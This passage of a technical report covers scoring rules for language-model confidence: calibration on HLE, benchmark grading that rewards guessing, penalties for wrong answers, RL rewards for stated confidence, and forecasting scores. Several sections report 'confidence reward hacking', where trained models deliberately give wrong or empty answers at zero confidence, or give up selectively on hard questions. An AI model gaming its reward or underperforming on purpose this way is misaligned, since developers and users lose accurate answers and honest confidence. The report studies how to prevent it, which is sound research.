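| Nova Pro | 4.4% | 80 | 96 |

Gemini's calibration error was almost as large as it would have been if the model had been certain of every answer. It was still far below Nova Pro's, mainly because Gemini got more answers right. If a model keeps stating the same excessive confidence, its calibration error falls as its accuracy rises, so a falling error is weak evidence that models have become better at judging their own answers. GPT-5.4 Pro and Claude Opus 4.7 each had a noticeably smaller error than they would have had if they had always been certain.

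Scale Labs calls calibration an important metric but ranks the models on its leaderboard by accuracy. By autumn 2026 the top entry had an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39, while the second had an accuracy of 46.5% and a calibration error of 20. An entry much further down, with an accuracy of 20.3%, had a calibration error of 34, lower than that of most models above it. The leaderboard listed no calibration error for Claude Sonnet 5.5, a new entry with an accuracy of 46.1%.

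The way the organisers chose the questions also inflates the calibration error. They considered an exact-answer question only if several leading models of the time had failed it. Suppose a well-calibrated model states 0.9 confidence on each of 1,000 questions and gets 900 right. If the organisers keep only the 100 it missed, its calibration error on those is 90. The first results, in which models had calibration errors above 80 and accuracies below 10%, therefore overstated how overconfident those models were in general. The organisers didn't use newer models to filter the questions, though these models probably share some of the older ones' weaknesses.

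Mistakes in the answer key have a similar effect, because they make a model that is rightly confident look overconfident. FutureHouse, a research organisation, estimated in 2025 that about 30% of the key's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be wrong. The organisers have since launched HLE-Rolling, a version they keep correcting.

Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, researchers at OpenAI and Georgia Tech, object to using calibration error to measure hallucination, by which they mean confident, plausible falsehoods (*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, *Nature*, 2026). A model that always answers wrongly with 0% confidence has zero calibration error and a perfect log loss score. One that always answers correctly with 0% confidence has the worst possible calibration error, although it never hallucinates. These problems matter a great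 deal once developers use such scores as training rewards, as the next section describes.

### Why grading by accuracy rewards guessing

The *Nature* paper's main argument is about benchmarks that ignore confidence. Most give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". If a model assigns its best answer a 5% chance of being right, its expected score is 0.05 points for answering and 0 for declining. Kalai and colleagues prove that declining is never the best response under such grading, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the possible answers.

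Results from two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions, illustrate the effect. The models received the questions once with no mention of scoring and once with a note telling them to make their best guess. The last column shows correct answers minus wrong answers.

| Model and instructions | Correct | Wrong | No answer | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, scoring not mentioned | 16.0% | 20.8% | 63.2% | −4.8 |
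| o4-mini, scoring not mentioned | 20.6% | 76.8% | 2.6% | −56.2 |
| GPT-5-mini, told to guess | 21.8% | 76.7% | 1.5% | −54.9 |
| o4-mini, told to guess | 20.2% | 79.3% | 0.4% | −59.1 |

In the ordinary test, o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini, even though it gives almost four times as many wrong answers. When both models are told to guess, GPT-5-mini is slightly more accurate. It scores lower in the ordinary test because it declines questions on which a guess would sometimes be right.

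Kalai and colleagues also checked ten evaluations that influential leaderboards use. Only WildBench, which grades replies to real users on a 10-point scale, gives any credit for expressing uncertainty, but "I don't know" may still get only 3 or 4 points while a fair answer containing factual errors gets 5 or 6. The programming benchmark SWE-bench gives a model that admits it has no solution the same score as one that submits a faulty patch. Developers choose data, training methods and finished models partly by such scores, so Kalai and colleagues argue that the scores sustain hallucination even after other methods have reduced it.

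The paper traces the falsehoods themselves to pretraining. A stranger's birthday can't be inferred from a pattern, so a model can learn it only from the training text. In a simplified setting, Kalai and colleagues prove that a calibrated pretrained model gives false answers at a rate of at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in 100 million training examples appear once, the full formula gives an error rate of at least 18%. Models rarely get a country's capital wrong, because capitals appear many times in the training text. The share of things seen once is also an estimate of how much remains unseen. Alan Turing devised this estimate, and I. J. Good published it a year after he proposed the logarithmic rule.

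### A penalty that sets the threshold

The proposed remedy is to take away points for wrong answers and to tell the model how many. Choose a threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A correct answer gets 1 point, declining gets 0, and a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points. If a model's chance of being right is $c$, its expected score from answering is

$$c - (1-c)\,\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{c-t}{1-t}$$

Answering raises the model's expected score when its confidence $c$ is above the threshold $t$ and lowers it when $c$ is below $t$.

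| Threshold $t$ | Cost of a wrong answer | Expected score at 60% confidence | Expected score at 80% confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 0.75 | 3 | −0.6 | 0.2 |
| 0.9 | 9 | −3.0 | −1.0 |

An evaluator can get the same incentives without negative scores by giving $t$ points for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. An exam that gives 75% credit for a blank is easy to understand. Kalai and colleagues used this version in their main experiment.

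*Why Language Models Hallucinate*, a 2025 preprint by Kalai and colleagues, argues that training and evaluation reward guessing. When it appeared, the blog The Algorithmic Bridge remarked in *OpenAI Researchers Have Discovered Why Language Models Hallucinate* that this central claim was not new. Penalties for wrong answers are also an old idea, and Kalai and colleagues cite work from 1970. They add what they call an open rubric, which states the scoring rule in the question. They also want it used in mainstream benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence beside a dozen accuracy scores, and they suggest SWE-bench as one place to start.

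A single threshold gives little information about a model's confidence. At $t = 0.75$, a model that is 76% sure and one that is 99% sure both answer, and neither scores higher by reporting how sure it is. An evaluator can learn more by repeating the test at several thresholds, but this takes several times as much computation. Researchers including Tan, Lin and colleagues have combined many thresholds into a single reward for stated confidence (*On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, 2026).

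### Testing the incentive

Kalai and colleagues tested whether the rubric changes which methods a developer would want to use. To reduce hallucination, they had the model answer each question twice and decline if it judged the two answers inconsistent. The table gives scores on SimpleQA before and after adding this check. Net score is the share of correct answers minus the share of wrong ones, which corresponds to a threshold of 0.5.

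| Model | Accuracy, rule not stated | Net score, rule not stated | Accuracy, rule stated | Net score, rule stated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 → 0.61 | 0.43 → 0.52 | 0.71 → 0.73 | 0.46 → 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 → 0.42 | 0.05 → 0.28 | 0.50 → 0.51 | 0.18 → 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 → 0.36 | 0.02 → 0.21 | 0.49 → 0.51 | 0.22 → 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 → 0.34 | 0.07 → 0.14 | 0.46 → 0.47 | 0.14 → 0.17 |

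The check lowers every model's accuracy when no rule is stated, so a developer who looks only at accuracy would reject it. It improves every score when a rule is stated, partly because the method changed. In the stated-rule accuracy test, the model picked the better of its two answers instead of declining.

The second column of scores suggests that the penalty matters more than announcing it, since the check improves every model's net score even when the model doesn't know about the penalty. Announcing the penalty mainly makes the test fairer. For example, Claude Opus 4.5 had been declining many questions, and its accuracy rose from 0.37 to 0.46 when it was instructed to guess.

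### Benchmarks that penalise wrong answers

The best-known current benchmark of this kind is *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), from the testing company Artificial Analysis. It has 6,000 questions on 42 topics and is scored from −100 to 100, as the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones. Declining to answer leaves the score unchanged, so the confidence threshold for answering is again 0.5.

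In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy (57%) and that a version of Grok 4.20 had the lowest hallucination rate (17%). The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions a model did not get right, so a model can have a low rate and still answer few questions correctly.

Like any single score, the index can be the same for very different models. A model that gets 57% right and 43% wrong has an index of 14, and so does one that gets 30% right, gets 16% wrong and declines the rest. A user would want to treat the two very differently. Artificial Analysis (2025) found this pattern among the leading models when the benchmark launched. Anthropic's models ranked near the top because they hallucinated less, and OpenAI's and xAI's did because they knew more.

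Penalised scoring has become somewhat more common since. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) includes AA-Omniscience among its factuality benchmarks, and the current version of the benchmark reports a Net Score. Anthropic also used a net score in its system card for Claude Opus 4.6. Most of these are dedicated tests of factual reliability, and Kalai and colleagues consider such tests insufficient. HLE still ranks models by accuracy. Brier and logarithmic scores are common mainly in forecasting benchmarks, which a later section covers.

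### Objections

Kalai and colleagues concede that users rarely state a threshold. A model that declines appropriately when a prompt states the penalty may not do so when someone just asks about a drug dose. A test with unstated penalties that depend on context could check whether the model can infer the stakes. Their scheme also sorts every response into correct, wrong or declined, so it has no category for a hedged answer such as "I would guess 1912".

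High thresholds require a very accurate answer key. If 30% of a benchmark's keyed answers are wrong and a model cannot identify which, even a model that assigns probability 1 to the correct answer has only a 70% chance of getting the point. At a threshold of 0.75, it should decline every question. This could be a problem for HLE's chemistry and biology questions, and it would affect the best models most.

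A more basic dispute is how much of models' overconfidence grading explains. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) agrees that under ordinary grading the optimal strategy is never to decline to answer, but lists other causes of overconfidence. Fine-tuning can sharpen a model's probabilities, human raters reward confident answers whether or not they are right, and models cannot distinguish their own ignorance from ambiguity in the question. If these causes dominate, new rubrics would measure overconfidence better but do little to reduce it.

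The SimpleQA experiment does not settle this, because it used finished models and did not train any under the new scoring. It does show that telling a model the penalty is not enough. When the instructions set the threshold at 0.75 or 0.9, the models declined more often, but without the consistency check all four still scored below zero at both thresholds, worse than if they had declined every question.

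## Rewarding a model for the confidence it states in its own answers

Besides grading finished models, developers can use a scoring rule as a training reward. The model reads a question, writes an answer, and states a confidence $c$, its probability that the answer is right. A checker compares the answer with the key, and the model receives a reward of $f(c)$ if it was right and $g(c)$ if it was wrong. If its chance of being right is $q$, the expected reward is

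$$q\,f(c) + (1-q)\,g(c)$$

Developers who train models to reason usually give a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so the model's stated confidence doesn't affect its reward. Under the logarithmic rule, a model that states confidence $c$ receives $f(c) = \ln c$ if its answer is right and $g(c) = \ln(1-c)$ if it is wrong. Its expected reward is highest when $c$ equals $q$, the probability that the answer is right.

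Unlike a weather forecaster, who can't control whether it rains, a model can make sure that its own answer is wrong.

### How training uses the reward

In GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, the model writes a group of responses to the same question. Suppose it writes four, and each response's reward is 1 for a right answer or 0 for a wrong one, minus the Brier penalty for its stated confidence.

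| Answer | Stated confidence | Reward | Reward minus group average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0.8 | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Right | 0.6 | 0.84 | 0.52 |
| Wrong | 0.7 | −0.49 | −0.81 |
| Wrong | 0.2 | −0.04 | −0.36 |

The last column is called the advantage. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the tokens of responses with a positive advantage more likely and those of responses with a negative advantage less likely, in proportion to the size of the advantage. The process then repeats with other questions. Nobody has to know $q$ for any question. If the model is right 40% of the time on some kind of question, stating 0.7 gets a lower average reward than stating 0.4, so the model gradually states 0.7 less often on those questions.

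The original GRPO also divides each advantage by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. This step can damage calibration, for reasons given at the end of this section. An older method, proximal policy optimization (PPO), trains a second network to predict the reward and subtracts that prediction instead of the group average.

### Training only the confidence

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) used the logarithmic rule as the reward, with clipping to keep it finite. The model first wrote its answer, which training treated as fixed, and then stated its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10. Training changed only how the model chose this number, so the model could not increase its reward by changing its answer.

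They trained Llama 3 8B Instruct, a model with 8 billion weights, with PPO on trivia questions from TriviaQA. The table compares the result with three other ways of getting a confidence estimate.

| Method | ECE | AUROC | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asking the model before training | 0.346 | 0.586 | 63.1% |
| Agreement between several sampled answers | 0.113 | 0.821 | 62.2% |
| Trained probe | 0.019 | 0.817 | 59.3% |
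| Rewarding Doubt | 0.023 | 0.859 | 63.1% |

Before training, the model mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards it used much more of the scale, and its accuracy stayed the same. The probe, a separate classifier that estimates correctness from the model's internal activity, was about equally well calibrated but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. On QAMPARI, whose questions have several correct answers, Rewarding Doubt reduced the expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.532 to 0.082.

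The method worked less well on some other models. It cut the ECE of Qwen 2.5 3B from 0.533 to 0.148, while a probe on the same model reached 0.019. The improvement in calibration also transferred only partly to new subjects. When Bani-Harouni and colleagues tested the model trained on trivia, its ECE fell from 0.448 to 0.115 on medical exam questions but hardly changed on a test of common sense (0.282 before training and 0.293 after), although its AUROC on that test rose from 0.54 to 0.64. All the models had between 3 and 9 billion weights.

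### When the model can also choose its answer

Developers would often prefer to improve a model's answers and confidence together, but the logarithmic reward alone can't do this. The maximum reward is zero, and the model can get almost that much by writing an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence $c$ near 0, for which it receives $\ln(1-c)$. The expected reward for an honest attempt is minus the entropy of $q$, which can match this only if the model is certain of being right.

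Tan and colleagues call this confidence reward hacking. When they trained Qwen 2.5 3B with log loss as the only reward, its accuracy on four sets of questions was never above 0.03%. Using only the Brier score had the same effect. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) also used the Brier score as the only reward, for a larger model that they had already trained to answer well. The model began to give empty or trivial answers with a confidence of 0, and its accuracy fell to zero, so its calibration was perfect.

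The natural repair is to add 1 to the reward for a right answer. An honest attempt then has the expected reward

$$q + q\ln q + (1-q)\ln(1-q)$$

A deliberately wrong answer still earns about zero. An honest attempt therefore has a higher expected reward only if $q$ is greater than the entropy of $q$, which is true above $q \approx 0.648$. Below that, answering wrongly on purpose maximizes expected reward. For example, if a model has an even chance of being right, the expected reward for an honest attempt is 0.5 − 0.693 = −0.193.

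The next table gives the expected reward of an honest attempt under three reward functions. A deliberately wrong answer with stated confidence near 0 earns about zero under all three.

| Chance of being right | Logarithmic alone | 1 if right, plus logarithmic | 1 if right, minus Brier penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.325 | −0.225 | 0.01 |
| 0.3 | −0.611 | −0.311 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | −0.693 | −0.193 | 0.25 |
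| 0.7 | −0.611 | 0.089 | 0.49 |
| 0.9 | −0.325 | 0.575 | 0.81 |

With the Brier penalty, the expected reward of an honest attempt is $q - q(1-q) = q^2$. This is positive and rises with $q$, so the model earns more reward by being right more often.

### Why the Brier term works and the logarithmic term does not

The convex curve $G$ from the proof of propriety explains the difference. Here $G(q)$ is the expected reward of an honest attempt:

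$$G(q) = q\,f(q) + (1-q)\,g(q)$$

Its slope is

$$G'(q) = f(q) - g(q) + \big[\,q\,f'(q) + (1-q)\,g'(q)\,\big]$$

Under a proper rule the bracket is zero, because a small change in the stated confidence can't help a model that is already honest. The slope is therefore $f(q) - g(q)$, the reward for being right minus the reward for being wrong at that confidence.

If the expected reward for honest reports falls anywhere as the chance of being right, $q$, rises, a model can earn more by deliberately answering worse. Suppose the expected reward is higher at $q = 0.1$ than at $q = 0.2$. A model with a 0.2 chance of being right could make a real attempt half the time, write gibberish the other half, and always state a confidence of 0.1. It would then be right 10% of the time and perfectly calibrated, and it would earn more than if it had always tried its best.

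To prevent this, the curve must never fall. A convex curve's slope is lowest at its left edge, so only the slope there needs checking. A bonus of $\lambda$ for right answers adds $\lambda$ to the slope everywhere. The Brier curve starts with a slope of −1, so a bonus of 1 is just enough. The logarithmic curve is vertical at the left edge, so no finite bonus is large enough. This is why Damani and colleagues prefer a bounded rule. They prove that any bounded proper rule rewards both accuracy and honest confidence when combined with a large enough correctness bonus.

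Tan and colleagues generalise this to rewards in which the bonus may depend on the stated confidence. They prove that a smooth pair $f$ and $g$ is unhackable, in the weak sense that neither dishonesty nor deliberate error can raise the expected reward, exactly when it meets three conditions:

- The ratios $f'(c)/(c-1)$ and $g'(c)/c$ are equal at every confidence.
- Their common value is never positive.
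- As $c$ approaches 0, $f(c)$ is at least as large as $g(c)$.

When the ratios are equal, the expected reward has zero slope at the honest report, and their sign makes that point a maximum. If their common value is always negative, the model does strictly best by reporting honestly and making a full effort. The last condition requires a right answer given with almost no confidence to earn at least as much as a wrong one.

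Full boundedness turns out to be more than is necessary. Tan and colleagues include a reward, which Wu and colleagues proposed, with

$$f(c) = c, \qquad g(c) = c + \ln(1-c)$$

Its penalty for a confident mistake is unlimited, as under the logarithmic rule, yet it meets all three conditions. The problem with the logarithmic rule is its reward for correct answers, $\ln c$, which severely penalises a model for being right after stating a low confidence. A model that assigns its answers a low probability of being correct can avoid that penalty by giving answers that are certain to be wrong.

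### A correctness reward with a Brier term

Damani and colleagues used the reward in the last column of the table above. They trained Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require the model to combine facts from several paragraphs. To create uncertainty, they removed one of the two relevant paragraphs from a third of the questions and both from another third. The model wrote its reasoning and answer, then an analysis of what might be wrong, and finally its confidence.

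They tested it on HotpotQA questions with both relevant paragraphs present, and on six other question sets covering trivia, mathematics, science and common sense. The classifier in the table is a second model of the same size, trained to predict whether the first model's answers were right.

| Training | Accuracy, HotpotQA | ECE, HotpotQA | AUROC, HotpotQA | Accuracy, other sets | ECE, other sets |
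|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Correctness only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Correctness only, with a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Correctness and Brier | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

The Brier term almost removed the expected calibration error (ECE) on HotpotQA and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. On unfamiliar questions, the ECE was still high at 0.21, but this was less than half the figure for training on correctness alone. In a separate run on mathematics problems, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10 and accuracy barely changed, but the separate classifier did equally well and had a better AUROC (0.78 against 0.67).

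Most of the improvement clearly came from the reward rather than from the written analysis of uncertainty. When Damani and colleagues asked the model trained on correctness alone to write the same kind of analysis, its ECE on HotpotQA fell only from 0.37 to 0.34. When they told the model trained with the Brier term to skip the analysis, its ECE rose only to 0.09.

They also tried Rewarding Doubt's approach with a Brier reward instead of a logarithmic one. Starting from the model they had trained on correctness, they trained only the analysis and the confidence. Accuracy stayed at 62.0% and the ECE was 0.08, but the AUROC was only 0.53. This suggests that training answers and confidence together can help, though the starting model may have limited the result. It had already learned to state high confidence nearly every time, which left little variation for reinforcement learning to learn from.

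Outside the Qwen 2.5 family, the same reward lowered ECE on HotpotQA from 0.38 to 0.09 for OLMo-2 7B, but only from 0.36 to 0.23 for Qwen3 8B, compared with rewarding correctness alone.

### Does hacking happen in practice?

Damani and colleagues tested whether a model would learn to earn more reward by giving a wrong answer with a confidence of 0, using a small task that made this strategy easy to find. The model saw up to five draws from an unknown distribution over five options and had to predict the next draw. It could also answer −1, which was always wrong. With the Brier term in the reward, the model predicted correctly 34.4% of the time and had an ECE of 0.02. With the logarithmic term, it soon answered −1 with a confidence of 0 on nearly every question.

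The HotpotQA results showed no sign of hacking. The version with the logarithmic term had an accuracy of 59.5% and an ECE of 0.07, slightly worse than the Brier version on both. However, these figures come from test questions with all the evidence present, so they would not reveal a model that had learned to give up only when evidence was missing.

Tan and colleagues did find that pattern. They trained Qwen 2.5 3B on a similar version of HotpotQA, with two sources removed at random from each question, and reported accuracy by difficulty. The last column comes from separate training runs on HotpotQA with nothing removed.

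| Reward | Easy | Medium | Hard | Nothing removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 62.7% | 42.5% | 21.0% | 65.7% |
| Logarithmic alone | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Correctness and logarithmic | 20.2% | 6.2% | 2.0% | 64.7% |
| Correctness and twice the Brier penalty | 53.0% | 23.2% | 9.6% | 65.1% |
| Correctness and Brier | 63.2% | 41.8% | 20.3% | 65.0% |
| Correctness and scaled-down logarithmic | 62.7% | 42.0% | 20.9% | 65.4% |

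Adding the full logarithmic term cut accuracy by about two thirds on easy questions and by nine tenths on hard ones. Doubling the Brier penalty also makes that reward hackable, but giving up increases the reward only when the chance of being right is below 0.5, and accuracy fell less. By the end of training, the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with a confidence of 0.

In the scaled-down version, a right answer earns $1 + k\ln c$ and a wrong one $k\ln(1-c)$, with $k = 1/\ln 202$, or about 0.19. The slope of the honest-reward curve is then

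$$1 + k\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

which is negative only when $q$ is below 1/203. The model stated whole numbers from 0 to 100, and the researchers converted these into confidences between 1/202 and 201/202. The part of the curve that falls lies just below the lowest confidence the model could state, so hacking could not pay. A developer who likes the logarithmic rule can therefore keep its shape, provided that its weight is small enough for the lowest confidence on the scale.

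The same hackable reward had very different effects on different data. On HotpotQA with nothing removed, adding the full logarithmic term lowered accuracy by one percentage point. On DeepMath, a set of difficult mathematics problems, accuracy fell from 39–53%, depending on difficulty, to almost zero. On the hard questions in another mathematics set, BigMath, it fell only from 32.3% to 27.5%, even though giving up should have earned more reward on most of them. Tan and colleagues leave the cause open, but one likely reason is that reinforcement learning can strengthen only what a model already does occasionally. If the model almost never writes a hopeless answer with a confidence near 0, it has little chance to learn that such answers earn more.

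Selective hacking is also easy to miss, because a model's overall accuracy can still rise if it gives up on hard questions while improving on easy ones. Anyone who trains with a hackable reward should at least check accuracy separately at each level of difficulty.

### Confidence as an answer to every threshold at once

Suppose a model takes the abstention test from the previous section at every threshold $t$ between 0 and 1. A right answer scores 1 point, declining scores 0 and a wrong answer scores $-t/(1-t)$. The model states a single confidence $c$ instead of deciding at each threshold, and we count it as answering at every threshold below $c$ and declining at every threshold above it.

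If the evaluator gives threshold $t$ a weight of $w(t)$ and adds up the points, the totals are

$$f(c) = \int_0^c w(t)\,dt, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c w(t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt$$

The model does best under this reward by reporting its true confidence, because that leads to the right decision at every threshold. Giving a wrong answer on purpose can't help either. The model can get 0 at each threshold by declining, so a real chance of being right can only add to its expected total.

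With the weight $w(t) = 2(1-t)$, the integrals are

$$f(c) = 2c - c^2 = 1-(1-c)^2, \qquad g(c) = -\int_0^c 2t\,dt = -c^2$$

This is exactly Damani and colleagues' reward, a point for correctness minus the Brier penalty. (In the earlier example of the road crews, the Brier score gave every threshold the same weight. The extra factor $1-t$ appears here because the penalty $t/(1-t)$ makes the stakes larger at high thresholds, and the factor cancels this.)

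For the logarithmic rule, $f'(c)$ is $1/c$, so the weight would have to be $w(t) = 1/t$. This gives the correct penalty for a wrong answer:

$$g(c) = -\int_0^c \frac{1}{1-t}\,dt = \ln(1-c)$$

But the reward for a right answer would be the integral of $1/t$ from 0 to $c$, which is infinite. The logarithmic rule weights thresholds near zero so heavily that no finite bonus for right answers would make every honest attempt worthwhile.

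Starting the integral at a small positive threshold $\varepsilon$ makes it finite, and the reward for a right answer becomes $\ln c - \ln\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 1/202$, dividing by $\ln 202$ gives $1 + k\ln c$, the scaled-down reward from the last row of the table. The reward for a wrong answer also matches, apart from a constant of less than 0.001. The seemingly arbitrary choice of $k$ therefore amounts to ignoring thresholds below about half a percent.

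Tan and colleagues prove that every unhackable reward is a weighted sum of this kind plus a fixed amount for right answers and a fixed amount for wrong answers, where the amount for right answers is at least as large. Equal weights on all thresholds give Wu and colleagues' reward, with $f(c) = c$. This reward penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence, while weights concentrated near zero penalize underconfidence more. In most of the experiments, models trained with weights concentrated near zero were more overconfident.

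A reward that can't be hacked can still train a model badly. On DeepMath, a model trained with Wu and colleagues' reward answered 33% of easy questions correctly, compared with 53% for a model rewarded only for correctness, even though wrong answers earned no extra reward.

Training with many thresholds seems to teach a model more than training with one. Damani and colleagues also trained a model with 1 point for a right answer, 0.5 for declining and 0 for a wrong answer. This corresponds to a single threshold of 0.5, so the model only had to determine whether its confidence was above 0.5, not by how much. Its accuracy on HotpotQA was 62.1%, the same as with the Brier term, but its ECE was 0.31 instead of 0.03.

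### How GRPO's normalisation produces overconfidence

Even a good reward can fail if the training method distorts it. In *Uncalibrated Reasoning*, Bereket and Leskovec (2025) studied forecasts of uncertain yes-or-no events, with the logarithmic score as the reward. They showed that GRPO distorts this reward when it divides advantages by the standard deviation of the group's rewards.

Suppose an event has a probability of 0.7, and a group contains two forecasts, 0.7 and 0.8. If the event happens, the forecast of 0.8 scores better by 0.134. If it does not, 0.8 scores worse by 0.405. The forecast of 0.8 scores worse on average, because 0.7 × 0.134 is less than 0.3 × 0.405. GRPO removes this difference in size when it divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. The better forecast of the pair then gets the same positive advantage whatever the margin, and the worse one gets an equal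 negative advantage. Since the forecast of 0.8 scores better 70% of the time, training favours it, even though the proper scoring rule favours 0.7.

In larger groups, the effect is easiest to calculate when the forecasts cluster closely around some value $m$, with a spread of $s$. If the event happens, a slightly higher forecast improves the score at the rate $1/m$, and the group's scores have a standard deviation of about $s/m$. If it doesn't happen, the score worsens at the rate $1/(1-m)$, and the standard deviation is about $s/(1-m)$. After the division, the expected gain from a slightly higher forecast is proportional to

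$$q\cdot\frac{1/m}{s/m} - (1-q)\cdot\frac{1/(1-m)}{s/(1-m)} = \frac{2q-1}{s}$$

The result no longer depends on the current forecast $m$, so if $q$ is above one half, training keeps pushing the forecasts up, even when they are already too high. The linear rule at the start of the report creates the same incentive. The Brier score gives the same result, because the division cancels its slopes too. Bereket and Leskovec estimated the advantages under a Brier reward and found a similar bias, though they did not train a model with that reward.

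The simplest experiment used 10,000 questions in 20 categories, where each category had its own probability of "yes", and the model could state any whole percentage from 1 to 99. After training with GRPO, the model said 99% for every category with a probability above one half and 1% for every category below. In a more realistic test, Qwen3-4B predicted whether reducing the activity of a particular gene would strongly affect a given trait of human cells, with outcomes taken from real experiments.

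| Training method | ECE, simulated | AUROC, simulated | ECE, gene experiments | AUROC, gene experiments | Accuracy, gene experiments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 0.239 | 0.75 | 0.292 | 0.69 | 67% |
| GRPO without the division | 0.002 | 0.82 | 0.036 | 0.72 | 68% |
| PPO | 0.005 | 0.82 | 0.038 | 0.72 | 67% |

Leaving out the division fixes the problem. Subtracting the group average still shrinks the advantages slightly, by a factor of $(G-1)/G$ for a group of $G$ responses, but this affects all forecasts alike, so it does not change which one is best. Accuracy was almost the same with and without the division because the distorted forecasts stayed on the correct side of one half, so a developer who monitored only accuracy would not have noticed the problem.

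The same bias can arise when a model states confidence in its own answers. If all the responses in a group give the same answer, they are all right or all wrong, just as all forecasts of one event face the same outcome. Groups that mix right and wrong answers behave differently, and Bereket and Leskovec did not study them. Damani et al. and Tan et al. both trained without the division, so their results do not show how much harm it would do there.

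## Scoring and training AI forecasters of world events

Confidence reward hacking is possible because the model writes the answer whose correctness it is predicting, so it can choose an answer that is easier to predict. A model forecasting world events doesn't have that choice. If it forecasts whether US consumer prices will be at least 4.0% higher in March 2026 than a year earlier, an official report resolves the question, and the model can't make the event more predictable by answering differently. The event's probability stays fixed whatever probability the model reports, as the proof of propriety requires. The logarithmic score can therefore be the whole reward, with no bonus for right answers.

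The outcome also hasn't happened yet when the model answers, so the training text can't contain it. (Tests on past events are quicker, but the evaluator has to keep later news away from the model.) A widely read forecast can still change the event, and a forecaster allowed to skip questions can still skip the hard ones.

### Metaculus's two logarithmic scores

Metaculus is a public forecasting platform that also runs tournaments for AI systems. Metaculus prefers logarithmic scores because one of its main aims is to forecast rare events with large consequences. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* defines two versions. The baseline score compares a forecast with one that gives every option the same probability. If a question has $N$ options and the forecaster gave probability $p$ to the one that occurred, she gets

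$$100\times\frac{\ln p - \ln(1/N)}{\ln N}$$

For a yes-or-no question this is $100\,(1+\log_2 p)$, so a forecast of 0.5 scores 0 and certainty in the right outcome scores 100.

The peer score compares her with the $n$ other people who forecast the same question:

$$100\times\left(\ln p - \frac1n\sum_{j=1}^{n}\ln p_j\right)$$

Here $p_j$ is the probability that forecaster $j$ gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster can't change the others' scores, so subtracting their average doesn't change her incentive to be honest. The peer scores on each question sum to zero.

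Suppose Dana, Eli and Farah forecast whether a company will file for a stock-market listing by March.

| Forecaster | Probability of filing | Baseline, if it files | Peer, if it files | Baseline, if it does not | Peer, if it does not |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana | 0.9 | 84.8 | 75.2 | −232.2 | −166.6 |
| Eli | 0.6 | 26.3 | 14.4 | −32.2 | 41.3 |
| Farah | 0.3 | −73.7 | −89.6 | 48.5 | 125.3 |

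If the company doesn't file, Eli has done worse than a coin toss, so his baseline score is negative. His peer score is still positive because Dana's large loss lowers the average he is compared with.

Metaculus limits yes-or-no forecasts to between 0.001 and 0.999, so the baseline score runs from −897 to 99.9 and the peer score from −691 to 691. It averages each score over the time a question is open. If a question resolves early, the score is zero for the remaining time up to the planned closing date, which avoids the flaw in Good Judgment Open's old averaging. The AI tournaments mostly use a "spot" version, which scores only the forecast in place at one set time.

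The baseline score does not adjust for how hard an event is to predict. A forecaster who knows every probability exactly has an expected score of 0 on an event with a probability of 0.5, 53 at 0.9 and 92 at 0.99. The peer score does adjust for difficulty, because a surprise that lowers everyone's score equally cancels out, but it also depends on how well the other forecasters do. A forecaster who gave 0.7 to an event that happened scores 34 if everyone else gave 0.5, and −13 if everyone else gave 0.8. An average peer score of 20 in one tournament is therefore no evidence of more skill than an average of 15 in another with different questions or rivals.

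### ForecastBench's adjusted Brier score

ForecastBench, a benchmark from the Forecasting Research Institute, uses the Brier score. As Epoch AI describes it, the benchmark takes "market" questions from prediction platforms and generates "dataset" questions automatically from databases of share prices, economic statistics, armed conflicts and the like. New rounds of questions appear regularly, so most of the forecasters on the leaderboard have answered different ones. To compare them, ForecastBench subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty, $d_j$, before averaging:

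$$\frac1N\sum_{j=1}^{N}\Big[(p_j-o_j)^2-d_j\Big]+C$$

In this formula, $p_j$ is one forecaster's probability for question $j$, and $o_j$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if not. The constant $C$ returns the result to the usual scale. For market questions on the main leaderboard, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price on the day the forecasts were due. For dataset questions, a statistical model estimates the difficulty from all the forecasters' scores, allowing for differences in their skill.

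Suppose one forecaster gives 0.6 to an event the market had priced at 0.5, another gives 0.9 to a different event the market had priced at 0.9, and both events happen. The raw Brier scores are 0.16 and 0.01, so the second forecaster ranks higher. The difficulties are 0.25 and 0.01, so before the constant is added the adjusted scores are −0.09 and 0. The first forecaster now ranks higher, because the second only matched the market price.

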